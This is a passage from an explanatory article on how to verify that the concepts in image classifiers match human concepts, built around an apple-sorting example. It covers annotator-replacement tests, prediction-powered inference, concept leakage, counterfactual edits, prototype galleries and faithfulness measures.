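| CelebA | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Combining machine labels with the small set of human labels worked better than using either alone on all four collections. On Shapes3D, 340 images were less than 1% of the training set. Much of the benefit may come from the embeddings rather than the Gaussian process, because a simple linear classifier using the same embeddings and labels did about as well in some tests.

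The method also worked with DINO, which learns from images without text. DINO does not link the word "bruised" to anything, so the word's meaning has to come from the person's labels. This answers much of the objection about whose concept the labels record. But if the embeddings place bruises and russets close together, a few hundred labels may not be enough to separate them.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

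Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror propose a way to decide when machine labels are good enough in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). At least three people and the model label the same sample of examples. For each person in turn, the researcher checks, example by example, whether that person or the model agrees better with the other people.

Suppose the grower, an inspector and a picker label 100 photographs. On eight of them, all three people agree and the model gives the opposite answer, so whichever person is set aside does better than the model. The model does better only when the person set aside disagrees with the other two and the model agrees with those two. Say this happens three times with the grower, five times with the inspector and 14 times with the picker. For each person, all the other photographs are ties.

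| Person set aside | Person does better | Model does better | Person's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grower | 8 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Inspector | 8 | 5 | 0.03 |
| Picker | 8 | 14 | −0.06 |

Because the model is cheaper than a person, it can do somewhat worse and still win the comparison. It wins if the person's lead is below an allowance ε by a statistically significant margin, and it passes the test if it wins against at least half of the people. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, whose time is expensive, and 0.1 when they are crowd-workers. The model wins all three comparisons and passes with an ε of 0.2, but with 0.1, after the usual correction for making several comparisons, it wins only against the picker and fails.

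The test is much stronger evidence than an average rating, because people label the examples themselves and the model is compared with a real annotator. But it measures agreement with the group. If the picker disagrees because he counts russeting as bruising, the test scores his different concept as poor labelling, and the model does better by agreeing with the majority. The model can also pass despite making systematic mistakes. For example, all eight photographs on which it contradicted everyone could be of russets.

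### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

A model that fails the test can still be useful if its errors are measured. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates a quantity from many machine labels and subtracts the average error found in a small human-labelled sample.

Suppose the packing house wants to know how often the sorter's "bruised" agrees with the grower's. For each photograph, let a be 1 if the sorter agrees with the vision-language model and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the same for the sorter and the grower. The estimate is

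(average of a over N photographs) − (average of a − b over the n photographs that the grower labels)

The sorter agrees with the vision-language model on 94% of 10,000 photographs. The grower labels another 400, chosen at random from the same archive, and disagrees with the vision-language model on 24 of them. The sorter's label matches the model's on 20 of these and hers on four. The average of a − b is (20 − 4)/400, or 4%, and the corrected estimate is 94% − 4% = 90%.

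The standard error is the square root of Var(a)/N + Var(a − b)/n, where Var means variance. Here it is √(0.0564/10,000 + 0.0584/400), or about 0.012, which gives a 95% margin of about 2.4 percentage points. If the packing house used only the grower's labels and the sorter agreed with her on 360 of the 400 photographs, it would also estimate 90%, but with a margin of 2.9 points. Reaching 2.4 points with her labels alone would take about 590 photographs, so the machine labels save her from labeling about 190.

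The saving depends on how often the vision-language model agrees with her. If it disagreed with her on more than about 9% of the photographs in this example, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one from her 400 labels alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids this in large samples by giving unhelpful machine labels less weight.

This method also addresses the objection that the comparison only shows whether two models agree. The corrected estimate measures agreement with the grower even if the vision-language model labels every russet as bruised, because her labels show the average effect of that mistake. In Oikarinen and colleagues' approach, by contrast, a confident wrong guess from SigLIP can still distort the result after two correct human answers.

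The correction changes the overall rate, not the individual labels, so the packing house still couldn't use the vision-language model's labels to decide which russets are bruised. To get the sorter's agreement rate for russets alone, it would need to have the grower label a random sample of russets, then calculate the correction from those labels.

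## What agreement with labels leaves unverified

Suppose the grower labels every photograph in the probe set and the sorter's "bruised" value matches all of her labels. The value then contains the information in her labels, but it may contain other information too. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses terms from information theory, calling a representation sufficient for a concept if it keeps all the information about the concept and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Agreement with labels is evidence that a value is sufficient but not that it is minimal, so the value may still leak information beyond the concept.

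### Predicting position from shape and size

Marconato and colleagues illustrate leakage with dSprites, a dataset of computer-drawn white shapes on a black background. They train a model on images of centred shapes to output two concepts, shape and size, using correct labels for both. They then freeze the model, move the shapes towards the top-right or bottom-left corner, and train a second predictor to tell which corner each shape is closer to, using only the model's shape and size values. Neither concept depends on position, so the predictor should be right about half the time. When it does better, the "shape" and "size" values must contain information about position.

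Leakage, written Λ, is the predictor's gain from seeing the concepts:

Λ = (best average log-likelihood with the concepts) − (best average log-likelihood without them)

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the right answer. If both corners are equally common, the best a predictor can do without the concepts is to give each corner 50%, which scores log₂ 0.5, or −1. Suppose the concepts let a predictor pick the right corner in 80% of cases, and it gives its pick a probability of 80% each time. Its average score is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about −0.72. The leakage is the difference between the two scores, about 0.28 bits.

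Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage lies between two limits:

I(Z;Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G′;Y)

Z stands for the concept values, Y for the label to predict (the nearer corner) and G′ for the factors that should be absent from the concepts (the position). I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The upper limit holds because the concepts can't reveal more about the corner than the position does, which is 1 bit here. The lower limit means that anything the concept values reveal about the corner counts as leakage. If the model computes its values without randomness, Λ is exactly I(Z;Y).

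Leakage can reach its maximum even when concept accuracy is perfect. In the earlier example of four apples, the sorter's "bruised" value matched every label, but it was 0.3 or 0.9 for the russeted apples and 0.1 or 0.7 for the smooth ones. The value therefore leaks 1 bit about russeting, the maximum. The correlation between the value and "russeted" was only 0.32, because no single cutoff separates 0.3 and 0.9 from 0.1 and 0.7. The definition of leakage uses the best possible predictor because a linear one can miss information like this.

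### What zero leakage proves

In the preprint of their paper, Marconato and colleagues conclude that leakage can be zero only if the concepts contain no information at all about the absent factors. They rely on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing information cannot add to it. But the inequality appears to run the other way. The corner depends on the position alone, so the concept values cannot reveal more about the corner than about the position:

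I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;G′)

The left side can therefore be zero while the right side is not. Suppose a shape can be in any of the four corners, and the "size" value is slightly higher for shapes on the right. A predictor using that value to tell top from bottom will do no better than chance, so the leakage for the top/bottom label is zero, even though the value still reveals whether the shape is on the left or the right.

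A result of zero therefore rules out leakage only for the label used in the test. But if the concepts contain no information about the absent factors, they cannot leak any, so the claim that aligned concepts are free of leakage still holds.

The packing house could test several labels by trying to predict russeting, apple variety and the lamp over the belt from "bruised" alone. It can't test for a factor that nobody recorded. The predictor it uses may also be weaker than the best possible one and miss information that "bruised" contains. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of predictor affected how stable their leakage measure was. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. They tested the measure mainly on synthetic data, with only preliminary trials on trained bottleneck models.

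### When leakage pays

Training gave the dSprites model no incentive to store position, since it was not trained to predict corners. Training often does give a bottleneck model an incentive to store extra information in its concepts, because that information can improve its final answers. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records. During training, the model may learn to store signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly also change the model's hidden estimate of whether the cancer has spread.

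Debole and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model that classifies people as male or female improves its score by storing the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four main causes: an incomplete list of concepts, concept representations with room for too much information, too little weight on the concept labels during training, and a final stage unsuited to the task. In a small experiment, they trained models to predict whether at least one of two yes-or-no concepts was present. When training gave the concept labels little weight, the values for the first concept followed the final answer more closely than they followed the concept itself.

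Parisini and colleagues propose two scores. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) measures how much more information a predicted concept contains about the final answer than the true concept does. Interconcept leakage (ICL) measures how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than the true ones do. Both scores use the true concepts as a baseline because even a true concept, such as bruising, should contain some information about whether the sorter will reject an apple. They report that these scores were better than earlier measures at predicting how models behaved when users corrected the predicted concepts.

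*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both scores for four kinds of concept model.

| Model | How it handles concepts | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | one number per concept | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | a list of numbers per concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | a range of likely values per concept | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | a score for how well image, concepts and answer fit together | 0.002 | 0.000 |

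The two models with richer concept representations leaked more than the plain bottleneck, as Parisini and colleagues would expect, though each figure comes from a single training run. The ECBM's near-zero scores are misleading because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so leaking extra information into them would not improve its predictions. A packing house that chose a model by leakage score alone could end up with one whose explanations have little to do with its decisions.

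Errors in the labels can also look like leakage. Suppose the sorter should reject exactly the bruised apples, which make up half of all apples. A perfect "bruised" value carries 1 bit of information about the right verdict, while labels with a 13% error rate carry only about 0.44 bits. If the researcher treats those labels as the true concept, the perfect value's extra 0.56 bits look like leakage.

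Debole and colleagues instead sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. They then add concepts in that order and compare how well the learned and true versions predict the answer at each step. Their score is zero if the learned concepts never predict better than the true ones, and approaches 1 if the learned concepts predict much better throughout. The early comparisons are the most informative because they use concepts that should be nearly useless for the task.

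One remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before the model uses it. Parisini and colleagues say that a model cannot, by definition, leak if its concepts are rounded and trained separately from the final answer. Rounding removes information in the decimals, such as the difference between 0.1 and 0.3. But if the sorter wrongly ticks "bruised" for every russet, its ticks still contain information about russeting.

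### Concepts that always occur together

If every red apple in the probe set is bruised and every green one is unbruised, the labels for "red" and "bruised" are identical. Any score calculated from the labels will be the same for both names, and labelling more apples of the same kinds won't change this.

A few exceptions help a researcher choose between two names for a value only if the researcher looks at them separately. Suppose the grower labels 1,000 photographs of apples, of which 500 show apples that are both red and bruised, 490 show apples that are neither, and ten show apples that are only one of the two. A value that follows redness perfectly has a correlation of 0.98 with "bruised", and with ordinary labelling errors nobody would notice that the correlation falls short of 1. On the ten exceptions, though, that value disagrees with correct "bruised" labels every time. Even if 13%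 of the labels were wrong, the value that follows redness would match only one or two of the ten, while a value that follows bruising would match eight or nine.

CUB's species-wide labels, which Saralajew and colleagues examined, are a real example. They give the 11,788 photographs at most 200 different combinations of the 112 concepts, one for each species. If two concepts occur in exactly the same species, their labels are identical, so no score based on those labels can distinguish them.

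### Inputs unlike the probe set

A model that recognises a bird's species and infers its belly colour from that can match CUB's labels, but it will fail when the belly isn't the usual colour for the species. *SUB*, a 2025 benchmark, tests this with 38,400 synthetic bird pictures. They cover 33 species and 45 concepts from CUB, and in each picture one attribute, such as the wing colour or belly pattern, differs from the species' usual one. Bottleneck models struggled to identify the right concepts in these pictures, although earlier models had matched CUB's species-wide labels about 96% of the time.

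EML Munich, the research group behind the benchmark, also tested vision-language models by having them choose which of several options (every possible crown colour, for example) best fitted each picture. Overall, the models' accuracy was low but better than chance. They did worse than chance at detecting that the usual attribute was gone, and tended to select it as if it were still present. If the synthetic pictures had merely been hard for the models to process, the mistakes should have been more random. The pattern suggests that the models relied on the rest of the bird.

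The dSprites example involves a similar shift, from centred shapes in training to shapes near the edges. Marconato and colleagues expect the model's concepts to be much less reliable near the edges, even if they were separate from position in the training pictures. They suggest detecting unfamiliar inputs and handling them separately. The packing house could hide the word "bruised" whenever a photograph is very different from those in the probe set, since giving the grower no reason for a rejection is better than giving a wrong one.

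### Changing one attribute

Photographing an apple before and after dropping it directly tests whether a value tracks "bruised". In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built a large-scale version of this test for images. They warn that a value can match the labels for a concept because of the background or other things that tend to appear with it. To rule this out, they created synCUB and synCOCO, two collections of paired pictures in which each pair differs in exactly one attribute or object. For example, a bird's belly might be plain in one picture and striped in the other.

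The method first matches the directions of a sparse autoencoder to labelled concepts. An autoencoder often splits one concept between several directions, so the method can combine them. Suppose 100 apples are bruised, 60 darkly and 40 lightly, and one direction is active only on the dark bruises and another only on the light ones. Their F1 scores for "bruised" are 0.75 and 0.57. The method picks the better direction, sets aside the apples it covers, and looks for the direction that best matches the rest. It then counts an apple as bruised if either direction is active, which raises F1 to 1. It stops adding directions when another one no longer improves the score.

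Counting a concept as present when at least one direction responds works for a concept that comes in several kinds. It works less well for "striped belly", one of the paper's examples, if one direction responds to stripes and another to bellies, because a plain belly would then also count.

A larger dictionary has more directions, so it will contain more accidental matches. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

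They then run the paired pictures through the model. For each pair, the response is 1 if the matched directions switch on, −1 if they switch off, and 0 if nothing changes. When a plain belly becomes striped, the directions for "striped" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. If the packing house dropped 100 apples and its model's "bruised" directions switched on for 80 of them, off for 5 and stayed the same for 15, the average response would be 0.75. Directions that followed only redness would have an average response near zero, however well they matched the labels. Klotz and colleagues combine the two kinds of response into one score, TAPAScore.

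They found that larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less well to the changes, and they recommend dictionaries of moderate size. A researcher who looked only at the labels would have picked the larger ones. The two scores were still positively correlated, so agreement with labels is some evidence that a concept will respond correctly.

The on-or-off responses don't measure amounts, so they can't show whether a value rises steadily as a bruise grows (condition D2). Also, if a russet patch has already activated a direction, that direction can't switch on when a bruise appears, and the test counts this as no response.

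### Checking the edited pictures

A program that edits a photograph may change more than intended. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) examined methods that alter an image until a classifier's output changes. With one method, a single edit changed a person's hair colour, gender and makeup together, because those attributes were correlated in the classifier. If a concept value changed after that edit, it would be unclear which of the three changes caused it. Another method painted masks and textures onto faces and still scored well on some common automatic measures of edit quality.

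*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check for image edits. In one example, an image editor replaces seagulls with pigeons. A second model outlines the region where the change should be, and the check compares colours, edges and local structure before and after the edit. The edit passes if enough has changed inside the outline and little has changed outside it.

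This check shows only that the edit is in the right place. If the packing house asked for a bruise and the image editor drew a russet patch in the right place, the picture would still pass. The grower still has to look at a sample of edited pictures and judge whether only the bruising has changed. Her judgements matter most for concepts that people confuse with each other, because an image editor may also draw one in place of the other.

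### Looking at the evidence behind a concept

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (ICML 2026) presents models that let people inspect a concept directly. For each concept, the models learn a small gallery of image parts, called prototypes, and use them as evidence that the concept is present. A user can check whether the gallery for "grey hair" shows grey hair or a background texture, and can remove or edit misleading prototypes. According to the paper, these models predict about as well as leading bottleneck models.

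Such a gallery could expose the apple sorter's main fault within seconds. If one of the prototypes for "bruised" is a patch of russeted skin, the grower can see it and delete it. She can do this without hundreds of labels, and even if nobody thought to put "russeted" on the list of concepts.

Like a set of top-activating images, a gallery shows what the model classifies as a bruise but not the bruises it misses. A picture can also be ambiguous, like a heat map. The model might have picked a brown, soft-edged patch for its colour or for its edges, and it could extend the concept to different apples in each case. Marconato and colleagues also point to earlier models, including some built on similarity to training examples, whose concepts responded to parts of images with no obvious meaning. Inspecting prototypes therefore works well for finding faults but less well for ruling them out.

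### Asking people to choose between sets of pictures

People can also judge a concept by comparing sets of pictures, rather than by deciding whether a suggested name sounds right. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether two models had learned the same concept. Participants saw the pictures that most strongly activated a direction in one model, then chose which of two other sets was more similar to these. One set came from the supposedly matching direction in a second model, and the other from a random direction in that model.

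Eight colleagues and relatives of the researchers completed 2,063 trials in total, after ten practice rounds each. The directions came from three groups, and all of them could be used to recognise an ImageNet category accurately in the first model.

| Directions | Matching set chosen |
|---|---|
| the two models' dictionaries trained without any link | 51.7% |
| dictionaries trained together, but the automatic score rated the match poor | 58.6% |
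| dictionaries trained together, and the automatic score rated the match good | 66.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The odds of choosing the matching set were 1.5 times as high for good matches as for poor ones (95% interval 1.24 to 1.81), after allowing for differences between people and between directions. The automatic score therefore reflects something people can see.

The match was far from obvious even in the best group, where participants answered correctly in 66.5% of trials. If they either saw the right answer or guessed, they saw it in only about a third of trials. Results varied much more between directions than between people, so participants could probably see some matches clearly and others not at all. Dhimoila and colleagues say the study doesn't prove that every direction they selected is semantically correct.

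Their participants compared two models' concepts and never saw a concept's name. To check "bruised", the packing house could show the grower some apples that she has called bruised, then ask whether they are more similar to apples with a high "bruised" value or to apples with a high value for something else. If the "bruised" value responds to any brown patch, she would easily choose the high-"bruised" set over random apples, but might choose it over russets only half the time. The sets should include apples with middling values as well as those with the highest.

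### Concepts that play no part in the prediction

All of these checks concern what a concept means. They don't test whether the explanation is faithful, that is, whether the model's prediction depends on the concept. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) examines faithfulness for post-hoc explainers that find concepts without labels.

Many researchers test faithfulness by deleting a concept, usually by setting its value to zero, and seeing how much the prediction gets worse. Kumar and Ahuja object that zero may not remove the concept completely, or may disturb other concepts. Setting the value to zero can also put the model in a state that no real image produces, where its output means little.

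Their alternative, called SURF, treats the explanation as a formula and compares its output with the model's. An explanation usually shows how strongly each concept is present and how important it is for each possible answer. SURF multiplies the two and adds up the results:

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_ik c_k

Here c_k is the amount of concept k, α_ik is its importance for answer i, and ŷ_i is the score the explanation implies for that answer. After converting the scores to probabilities, SURF adds up their absolute differences from the model's own probabilities and halves the total. If the sorter gives "reject" 90% and the explanation implies 30%, the error is (0.6 + 0.6)/2, or 0.6. The error ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible).

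Kumar and Ahuja checked SURF and two earlier measures on explanations of known quality for an image classifier. The perfect explanation used the classifier's own final-layer directions as concepts and its weights as their importances. They then randomized the importances, and finally the concepts too. The table shows the probability error under each measure.

| Explanation | SURF | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure |
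|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| random importances | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| random importances and concepts | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

ICE's measure does not use the importances, so it did not detect the first kind of damage. One version of ConceptSHAP's measure, shown here, gave the completely random explanation the best score. This version trains a small network to predict the model's output from the concepts, so a good score can be due to what that network learned rather than to the explanation.

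Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven explainers on a classifier of everyday objects, with five concepts per class.

| Explainer | Probability error | Same top answer as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.20 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.38 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.43 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.63 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.88 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.88 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.93 | 0.2% |

ICE's explanations led to the model's top answer almost every time but misplaced 63% of the probability on average. They would show a reader the model's top answer but give a wrong idea of how much probability the model assigned to it and to the alternatives. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful, although the sparse autoencoder was much better than the rest.

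These explainers didn't use labels, so the results don't show how unfaithful an explanation made of label-matched concepts would be. The test also covers only a model's final layer. The results do show that an explanation can look convincing even when it has little to do with the model's output. Comparing concepts with labels can't detect this because it doesn't take the concepts' importances into account.

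A low SURF error does not prove faithfulness either. Suppose the sorter rejects apples because they are small, and in the test photographs the small apples are always the bruised ones. An explanation based on bruising would match every decision. To find out which property the sorter uses, the researcher has to change the internal value for "bruised", keep the others fixed, and see whether the decision changes.

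*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) turns such changes into criteria for training a model. Changing a concept that is absent from the image should not affect the output. The concepts that are present should together account for the output, and their separate effects should add up to the total. An optional criterion requires each concept that is present to contribute at least an equal share, such as a quarter if there are four. This prevents the model from relying on one concept and ignoring the others, but it seems too strict for some decisions. A bruised red apple may deserve rejection for the bruise alone, yet the criterion would require its redness to contribute half. The dataset's labels determine which concepts count as present, so wrong labels would also make the model's reasoning wrong.

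### What a verification claim has to state

A useful claim that a concept has been verified states whose concepts the researcher used, which inputs the check covered, how people made the labels, what the score was, and which further checks the concept passed. "The sorter's concept of a bruise has been verified" is too vague to rely on because it omits these details. With invented figures, the packing house's full claim might read as follows.

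| Item | The packing house's claim |
|---|---|
| Whose concept | the grower's "bruised", which counts marks of any size from knocks and excludes russeting |
| Which inputs | this season's apples, photographed on the belt; 10% are russeted |
| Which labels | the grower's ticks on 400 random photographs that played no part in choosing the value; she labelled 100 of them again a week later |
| Score | correlation 0.62, 95% interval 0.56 to 0.68; noise ceiling about 0.70 |
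| Response to change | the value rose for 46 of 50 apples after someone dropped them |
| Leakage | a predictor could not recover variety or lighting from the value |
| Role in the prediction | lowering the value changed "reject" to "accept" for most bruised apples |

The sorter's score of 0.62 is fairly good compared with a ceiling of 0.70, the highest score that a perfect concept could reach against these labels, though it would look mediocre without that comparison. But the ceiling is also an estimate, based on a correlation of 0.49 between the grower's first and second answers on only 100 photographs, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.79. The sorter's concept could be perfect if the ceiling is near 0.57, but it would have clear room for improvement if the ceiling is near 0.79. More repeated labels would narrow this range.

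Since russets caused the original trouble, the packing house should report its results for them separately. It should also label more photographs of russets, because only about 40 of the 400 show them.

The claim applies to one version of the sorter. If an engineer retrains it, the value called "bruised" may change even if the final verdicts stay the same, so someone will have to repeat the checks. The claim also applies only to readers who share the grower's concept of "bruised".

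The packing house should also list any checks that the sorter failed and any that nobody ran. In this example, nobody tested whether the bruise value also carries information about russeting, and nobody recorded the size of each bruise, so the grower doesn't know whether a higher number means a bigger bruise.
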